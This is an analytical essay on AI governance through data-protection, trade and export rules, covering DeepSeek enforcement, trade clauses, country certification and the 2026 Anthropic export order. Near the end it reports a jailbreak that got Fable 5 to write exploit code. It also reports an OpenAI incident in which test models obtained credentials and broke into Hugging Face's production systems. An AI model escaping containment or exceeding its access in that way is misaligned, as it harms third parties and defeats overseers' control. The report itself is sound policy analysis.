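Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that registered users could still log in through the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

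The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) uses the power in Article 58 of the GDPR to limit or ban processing. It lists these breaches: DeepSeek had not cooperated properly, had published an incomplete privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of the data, and had no representative in the EU. It treats storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure, not of the transfer rules.

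The ban on DeepSeek by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was still in force a year later. The Garante had also blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but OpenAI made changes that restored its service within weeks. DeepSeek had no local company for the Garante to fine, and the Garante had little to offer in return for cooperation.

On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop transferring personal data to China or meet the legal conditions for the transfers. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The report was based on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires safeguards for transfers to countries without an adequacy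 decision, such as China. The Spokesman-Review reports that the commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against a fine because she could not enforce one in China.

A notice under Article 16 requires a platform to review the complaint but not to remove the app. Apple and Google declined to remove it from their German stores.

Christakis argues that DeepSeek makes no transfer under the Board's own guidelines, because it collects data directly from its users. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his other objection, that the notice asks private companies to judge a complicated privacy dispute. He would reserve app-store measures for uncooperative companies without an EU base, and use a binding order under Article 9 of the same act, which the platforms could challenge in court.

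His second objection seems right, but the first may go too far. According to the Berlin statement, DeepSeek also passes data to Chinese processors, which are separate companies. DeepSeek is subject to the GDPR when it serves Germans, so this second step could be a transfer even if the first step is not. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company linked to ByteDance.

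The Korean case went much better for the regulator. According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025, let users keep their prompts out of training, blocked the flow of data to Volcano Engine and appointed a local representative. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The paper credits the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement, which includes ordering companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. In Europe, DeepSeek appointed a representative only in May 2025, after the Greek regulator intervened, and it still stores European users' data in China.

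Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released its R1 model. They think regulation helped keep its share low in the West, though American chatbots were already well established there.

### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since 8 April 2025, is closer to an export control than to a privacy law. It restricts Americans from giving certain data to companies and people linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Consent does not lift the restriction, and neither does removing the names. It applies once a company's deals over twelve months exceed a threshold:

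| Type of data | More than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Names and similar identifiers, when linked together | 100,000 people |

Some data about government sites and staff have no threshold. Selling or licensing data above the thresholds to a covered buyer is illegal, so a Chinese lab may not buy 20,000 American patients' records to train a model. Licensing a model trained on such records can also count as a prohibited sale of the data. In one of the rule's examples, a company licenses a chatbot to its Chinese parent, knowing that certain prompts could make it reproduce the health data it was trained on.

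Inference comes under the less strict category of vendor agreements. An American hospital group, for example, may send 20,000 patients' notes to DeepSeek's own API only if it meets federal security requirements, which include keeping the vendor from seeing readable, identifiable data. A hosted model has to read the notes, so the group would first have to remove anything that could identify a patient. The rule on data sales does not cover a patient who types her own history into the app, because the company collects the data from her directly. The rule does not affect a hospital that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them itself.

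### China's outbound rules

China also restricts exports of personal data. Under rules of March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment if, since 1 January of the current year, it has sent abroad the ordinary personal data of more than a million people or the sensitive data of at least 10,000. Below those levels it must file a standard contract or obtain a certificate, unless it has sent only the ordinary data of fewer than 100,000 people. That exemption does not cover sensitive data, so a Chinese insurer that sent one letter like Weber's to a foreign model would normally have to file a contract.

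"Important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, always needs an assessment. Regulators identify such data industry by industry. The rules on important data could matter more for AI than the personal data rules, because factory or mapping records may be valuable for training even if they contain no names.

China's data-export rules apply to both training and inference, because they cover exports of data whatever the purpose. They seldom affect queries to the leading American labs, which do not offer their services in China. A company may process foreign users' data in China and send it back without an assessment, as long as it adds no personal or important data from inside the country. DeepSeek can therefore answer a question from Berlin. But China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement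 bodies without official approval, which could prevent DeepSeek from fully answering a European regulator.

### What trade agreements forbid

Some governments have promised in trade agreements not to restrict data flows. The clauses in two agreements, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) and the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), have served as models for many others. The CPTPP includes Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK, and the USMCA has been in force since 2020.

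| | CPTPP | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Data flows | Members "shall allow the cross-border transfer of information by electronic means" for a covered company's business | Members may not "prohibit or restrict" such transfers |
| Server location | Members may not make companies "use or locate computing facilities" in the country as a condition of doing business | The same |
| Digital products | No "less favourable treatment" of another member's products than of similar ones; subsidies and broadcasting excluded | The same, but only subsidies excluded |
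| Source code | Members may not demand "transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use; mass-market software only | Covers all software, and algorithms expressed in the code |

Both agreements allow limits on data flows for a "legitimate public policy objective", if the limits are not arbitrary or a disguised trade barrier and go no further than the objective requires. A Canadian rule that foreign labs must protect health data as well as Canadian labs do would probably pass. A ban on sending any prompt abroad would probably fail, because requiring safeguards would achieve the same aim.

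CPTPP applies the same exception to server location. USMCA does not, so a member that required local servers would have to rely on general exceptions like those in GATS. If Canada certified only AI models that run on Canadian servers, that rule would be harder to defend against the United States than against Japan.

The clause on digital products protects computer programs, text and other digitally encoded products made for commercial sale or distribution. A model file sold under licence fits this definition well, but it is doubtful that free weights do, and a hosted model might count as a service instead. The clause also protects products created in another member country, so an American model built on Moonshot's weights could arguably be protected in Canada, even though China, where Moonshot is based, belongs to neither agreement.

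Neither agreement would stop most of the measures against DeepSeek. The EU is not a member of either, and the relevant chapters exclude government procurement, so members may refuse to buy a model for official use. Both also let a member take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, without requiring a war or similar emergency as GATS does.

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for rules on data flows, server location and source code in the WTO e-commerce talks, saying that Congress needed room to regulate. The resulting Agreement on Electronic Commerce contains none of these rules. The first joint review of USMCA was due on 1 July 2026. Unless all three governments confirm that they want to extend the agreement, they must review it every year and it ends in 2036. All three must also agree to any change to its clauses.

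### Source code and audits

Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has argued that source-code clauses could prevent governments from holding AI systems to account, because an audit may require access to the code. She wrote mainly about the clause under negotiation at the WTO and its possible effect on EU law, but the argument also applies to existing agreements.

Whether the source-code clause limits a safety audit depends on what the auditor needs. Suppose Canada requires an audit before a foreign lab may sell its model there. The clause does not apply if the auditor only sends the model questions and grades the answers. It probably does not cover access to the weights or the training data either, because neither is source code. It would apply if the auditor wanted the program that trained the model or the code of the filters that check its answers, and an auditor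 looking for a deliberately hidden behaviour might well want both.

USMCA has an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. A Canadian regulator that wanted to inspect one lab's filters could rely on this exception. It is less clear whether a law requiring the code of every model before sale would be "specific" enough. The exception does not mention private auditors or academic researchers, so Canada would be safer if the regulator obtained the code and hired an auditor to examine it.

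CPTPP has no equivalent exception for regulators. It lets members require changes to source code so that software complies with their laws, but does not expressly let them read the code. The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software that runs critical infrastructure, so a member could argue that a system falls outside it, though it would be hard to argue that a popular chatbot is not mass-market. Otherwise the member would need a general exception and would have to explain why tests without the code were not enough.

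Irion's concern is therefore strongest for independent audits under CPTPP and weak for ordinary testing. The EU's AI Act suggests that regulators can often do without source code. For high-risk systems, it gives authorities access to the code only if they need it to judge compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. A rule drafted that way would also be easier to defend in a trade dispute.

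### What the clauses do to trade

A study by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, tried to measure what members gain from such promises. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, Sisto and van der Marel found 537 provisions they considered relevant to AI in 137 preferential trade agreements (PTAs). About 60% were binding, and the rest were softer promises, such as to cooperate on standards. They sorted the provisions into five groups: customs duties, data protection, data flows and server location, newer data and AI issues, and intellectual property, which includes source code. For each pair of countries, they scored the "depth" of these promises from 0 to 1.

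They then used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries and estimates how far an agreement moves it from the prediction. Their basic equation was:

Exports = exp(a + b × agreement + c × depth + fixed effects) × error

"Agreement" is 1 if the countries have an agreement with such provisions and 0 otherwise, so *c* measures the effect of deeper promises beyond that of having such an agreement. The fixed effects remove anything specific to an exporter or importer in a given year, anything constant between two countries, and any steady trend in their trade.

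Binding provisions were associated with about 13% more trade in AI-intensive sectors, and non-binding ones with about 12% more. Both estimates were significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard of evidence. They held in data at four-year intervals but lost significance when the model included the previous or following period's provisions.

The trade data also end in 2020, before companies bought hosted access to large language models on any scale. A sector counts as "AI-intensive" if the share of its European firms using at least one AI technology in 2021 was above the median, so the category includes real estate, and wood and paper products. The estimates therefore describe trade in ordinary goods and services whose producers use some AI, and provide little evidence about sales of AI itself.

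The results for each group of provisions are more useful to a government choosing which clauses to sign. Binding promises on customs duties and data protection had a significant effect, but for data flows only non-binding promises did. Intellectual property provisions had no significant effect in either form. The study did not separate source-code clauses from other intellectual property provisions, so these clauses may still help exporters, but it provides no measured trade gain to weigh against the audits they might obstruct.

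## What these instruments could do for AI safety

Governments have used trade, tax and data rules on AI mainly to raise money, protect privacy or gain an advantage over a rival. Some of these rules could also make advanced AI safer. A government that fears a dangerous model might want to delay its release, make the lab test it, cut off someone who misuses it, slow the training of its successor, or raise money and change what labs find profitable. The table leaves out WTO commitments because they limit what a state may do and give it no means of acting.

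| Instrument | Delay a dangerous release | Require testing | Cut off a dangerous user | Slow a lab's training | Raise money or change incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs duties | No: a free file has no price | No: duty ignores test results | No: anyone may pay it | Slightly: chips cost more | Little: few taxable imports |
| VAT | No: due only on a sale | No: same rate for safe and unsafe models | No: it only leaves payment records | No: training is not a sale | Some money, mostly from consumers |
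| Digital services and income taxes | No: due after the lab earns | Only if the rate depends on a test | No: they fall on sellers | Slightly: less cash to reinvest | Yes, at the risk of American retaliation |
| Export licences for models | Yes, until the lab publishes | Yes, as a licence condition | Yes, if the lab can identify the user | No: training at home exports nothing | Yes: foreign sales are at stake |
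| Chip licences | Indirectly: a lab short of chips finishes later | Possibly, as a condition for data centres | Only users who need hundreds of chips | Yes, for foreign labs | Yes: labs badly want chips |
| Sanctions | Rarely: they mostly punish past conduct | No: a listing sets no tests | Yes, until the user finds a false name | Partly: no American cloud or bank | Yes: the threat deters |
| Import bans and conditions | Only in the country that imposes them | Yes, before launch there | Rarely: they bind sellers | No: the lab trains elsewhere | Yes, if the market is large |
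| Data-transfer rules | No: they cover data, not models | Privacy checks only | No: they bind whoever sends the data | Slightly: less foreign data to train on | Fines for privacy breaches only |

Export licences for chips are the only strong tool for slowing AI training, and they slow only foreign labs. An American lab that fills a data centre in Texas with Nvidia chips exports nothing and needs no licence, so the US government would need a domestic law to slow it.

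Foreign labs can also smuggle chips. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. That is about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, seven times as many as a Chinese company may now rent from a foreign data centre before the centre needs a licence. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that such controls can gain time but no longer decide who leads in AI. That time may be enough for safety if testers and defenders use it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get round any single point of control, and suggests combining limits on training compute with controls on access to inference.

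### Certifying countries instead of labs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main scheme for enforcing safety standards through trade. States would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards and check whether each country's regulators apply them. It would certify countries, not labs or models. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

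If B is certified and A is not, B would forbid the lab in A to sell there, in both the hosted and local-server cases. B would also turn away any car whose brakes an engineer had designed with the lab's model. The lab would lose its $100,000 contract, A's carmakers would lose a market, and A's data centres would run short of new chips. A's government could end all this by regulating its labs to the common standard.

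Certifying countries helps protect labs' secrets. National regulators would inspect their own labs and the international body would assess the regulators, so a lab's methods need not reach a foreign government. Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short.

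Collective punishment often fails because each country hopes others will bear the burden. Under the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law to get a certificate, so if B kept buying from A, it would risk its own access to the other members' markets. This makes the system self-enforcing, but Trager and colleagues accept that the departure of a few large markets could unravel it. If the United States left, B would have to give up either its certificate or American models and chips, and most countries would probably give up the certificate.

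A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, cited in support of the approach, found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, though governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

Members would also have to agree on what a certified country must forbid. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), only a few jurisdictions prohibit AI based on its capabilities, and most other prohibitions concern conduct. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only absolute bans, while some others permit activities under conditions. A treaty written in one of these forms would fit badly into the law of a country that uses the other.

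### What customs officers could check for ozone

Trager and colleagues take their models from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better test of their proposed trade bans, because it banned trade in the controlled goods with countries outside the treaty. Under the protocol's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, members had to stop importing the first group of controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members could exempt a non-member that kept to the same limits and reported its data.

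According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), the bans were meant to give outsiders a reason to join and to stop them from benefiting from other countries' cuts while making none. Exporters also had a reason to recruit new members. The treaty capped each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-member had to count 100 tonnes against its limit instead of 70. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty.

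Customs officers could enforce the bans because the original agreement covered just eight chemicals, which factories sold by the tonne and a laboratory could identify. Even small breaches appeared in the figures. In UNEP's *Decision XXII/16*, the members found South Korea in breach after it reported exporting 37 tonnes of a substitute chemical in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a country outside the relevant amendment.

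The treaty also told members to consider banning goods "produced with, but not containing" the chemicals, such as circuit boards cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 the members concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was not feasible. A finished board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used.

Brakes designed with an uncertified model pose the same problem and would be harder to police, since an engineer may use several models in a day and keep no record. WTO law adds a difficulty, because B would be treating physically identical brakes differently. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions in trade law can "arguably" cover the way a product is made.

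A state can check some parts of the AI trade. Advanced chips are most like the ozone chemicals, because they are cargo and few companies make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by Belfield for a non-proliferation treaty on such chips. A hosted service has a named seller, whose payments and connections B can block. A car with a model on board is like a refrigerator containing a controlled coolant, except that an inspector who finds the model file cannot reliably tell who trained it. Published weights are unlike any of the goods in the treaty, because anyone can copy them for almost nothing.

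The ozone treaty also had help that an AI treaty may lack. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market within five years. Developing countries got ten extra years and financial assistance. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air, and they later found unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical. According to the campaign group EIA (2025), the studies that followed found weaknesses in the treaty's institutions. Air samples can't reveal an unreported training run, though a large one uses a lot of electricity.

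The parts of the certification plan that cover chips and hosted services therefore look workable, but the ban on goods that merely embody AI does not. Without that ban, A's carmakers would have little reason to press their government to join, but A's labs would still have reason to.

### What the June order achieved

No country has adopted the certification plan, so the June 2026 order against Anthropic is the best evidence of what happens when a government cuts off access to a model on safety grounds. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the government lifted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. It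 also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards).

It is less clear how much danger this removed. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company had an interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop, a security news site, expects it to make defensive work with Fable 5 harder.

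Anthropic might have fixed the problem without an order, since it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. The administration evidently thought the company was not doing enough. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's response to the problem. The order probably made the company act faster and promise more, but it left no binding rule for the next lab. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

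### Who turned away from American models

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Washington published no criteria, at first made no exception for allies, and left customers without a contractual remedy. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. His worry extended beyond one company, because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

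Rivals quickly used the order in their marketing. The Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three announcements as responses to the order. Sakana's slogan plainly is one, but Z.ai and Rio could hardly have developed their models in a day or two, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of their release.

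There is much less evidence that customers moved. Commentators often quote figures such as the Chinese models' 41% share of downloads on Hugging Face, but these cover a year that mostly preceded the order, and low prices explain much of the growth. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries may turn to Chinese AI. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a count of lost customers.

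A real shift might take years to show. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of the GPS satellites. The United States could deny the signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Russia and China also invested in their own systems, and the combined cost ran to tens of billions of dollars.

Customers who switch from a hosted model to a downloaded one lose the provider's safeguards and monitoring. Subsidised access to a monitored cloud, one of the supervised alternatives that Gomes considers, might keep some of them within reach of auditors. For now, customers who switch also get a weaker hacking tool. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it did not gain full control to run its own code in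 any of them, while the strongest closed models did so in an average of 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would get less hacking help from those models.

### Danger inside the lab

Trade rules mostly begin to apply when something leaves the lab, but a model can do harm earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident with several of its most capable models, which it was running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. No customer was involved, and a licence requirement for foreign sales would not have prevented the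 incident. The June order covered Anthropic's own staff only if they were foreign, but a containment failure does not depend on an engineer's nationality.

A country with many customers could make access to its market depend on how a lab tests and contains models in its home country. The EU may already have some of this power. Ansari cites research finding that the AI Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that the details are undeveloped for the stage when models answer queries. The condition would influence a lab that earns $50 million a year in B, but not one that keeps its best model for its own research and sells nothing there.

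Testing requirements become expensive if every country sets its own. If twenty countries each charged $50,000 per model version, a lab with ten versions a year would pay $10 million, and a shared certificate would cut that to $500,000. International networks already let countries accept one another's accredited certifiers for other products, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends extending these networks to AI. The certificates would cover systems and companies, so this could start before governments agreed on certifying whole countries.

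### Taxes that ignore danger

A flat tax on a lab's revenue is the same whether its model can hack a bank or only translate text. B could use the tax to encourage testing by charging 3% on revenue from untested models and nothing on revenue from tested ones. A lab with 500 such customers would save $1.5 million a year by having its model tested, so it would accept a test that cost $500,000. A lab with 50 customers would save only $150,000 a year, so it would rather pay the tax.

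A reduced rate therefore suits moderate risks, where it matters little if a few labs pay instead of testing. B would need to ban sales of a model that might cause a catastrophe until it has been tested. Revenue from a flat tax can still help if B spends it on testers, whom many governments lack. Neither form of the tax reaches open weights.

### Safety or protection

American chip controls have combined safety concerns with rivalry from the start. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the controls of October 2022 reflected both the fear that China would misuse advanced AI, or build human-level AI first, and the aim of slowing China's progress. A Chinese-led report, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), criticises countries that pursue strategic advantage "under the guise of 'technology control'". One of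 its two co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, also helped to write the certification proposal, so one can evidently support trade measures while being suspicious of export controls.

The motives behind the June order are also disputed. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* attributes the order partly to suspicion of Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Such fears concern safety as well as geopolitics, since a hostile state with a strong hacking model could do great damage.

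It is better to judge a measure by whether it targets the danger than by guessing at motives. The June letter did not target the danger, because it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian hospital. Both lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. A rule limiting hacking functions to verified defenders of any nationality would have fitted the stated concern much better.

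Importing countries face the same suspicion. If B tests only foreign models, exporters will reasonably call it protectionism. Trager and colleagues point out that WTO rules on product standards favour measures based on international standards, which the organisation they propose could supply. A small country that demanded safety tests from American labs could also face the kind of pressure that made Canada drop its digital services tax. Twenty countries applying the same test would be harder to threaten, though even the EU's members could not agree on a common digital tax.

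### A threshold in writing

The June letter gave no standard that another lab could follow. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, blames the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions". Anthropic similarly says that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act.

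Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use;
- how easily others can find it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. Government testers might have disagreed, but the dispute would have been about a measurement both sides could repeat. A licence rule should not rely on this scale alone, because the companies writing the scale would also be subject to it.

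For open weights, the measurement has to come before publication. Moonshot sold access to K3 before publishing the weights, and British and American testers issued their assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing them. Neither government could have stopped the release. China's filing system suggests that a government with that power can require review before launch without crippling an industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 generative models had completed the Chinese filing by the end of 2025. But much of that review concerns political content, and a hacking test might take longer.

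A licence could, for example, bar a lab from openly releasing any model that gains full control in more than five of the 41 hacking tasks. K3 gained full control in none and would have passed, while the strongest closed models, which did so in about 20, would have failed. The threshold could be disputed, because K3's overall score rests on this single benchmark and has a wide margin of error. It would still track danger more closely than a limit on training compute, such as the 10^26 operations in the old Diffusion Rule.

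Ansari explains that training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability because a model trained with 10^24 operations may match one trained with 10^26 if it spends more computing on each answer, for instance by trying a problem many times and keeping the best result. This also complicates capability tests, since a model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed if given a thousand. A licence rule would therefore have to specify how much computing testers may use, as well as which score is too high.
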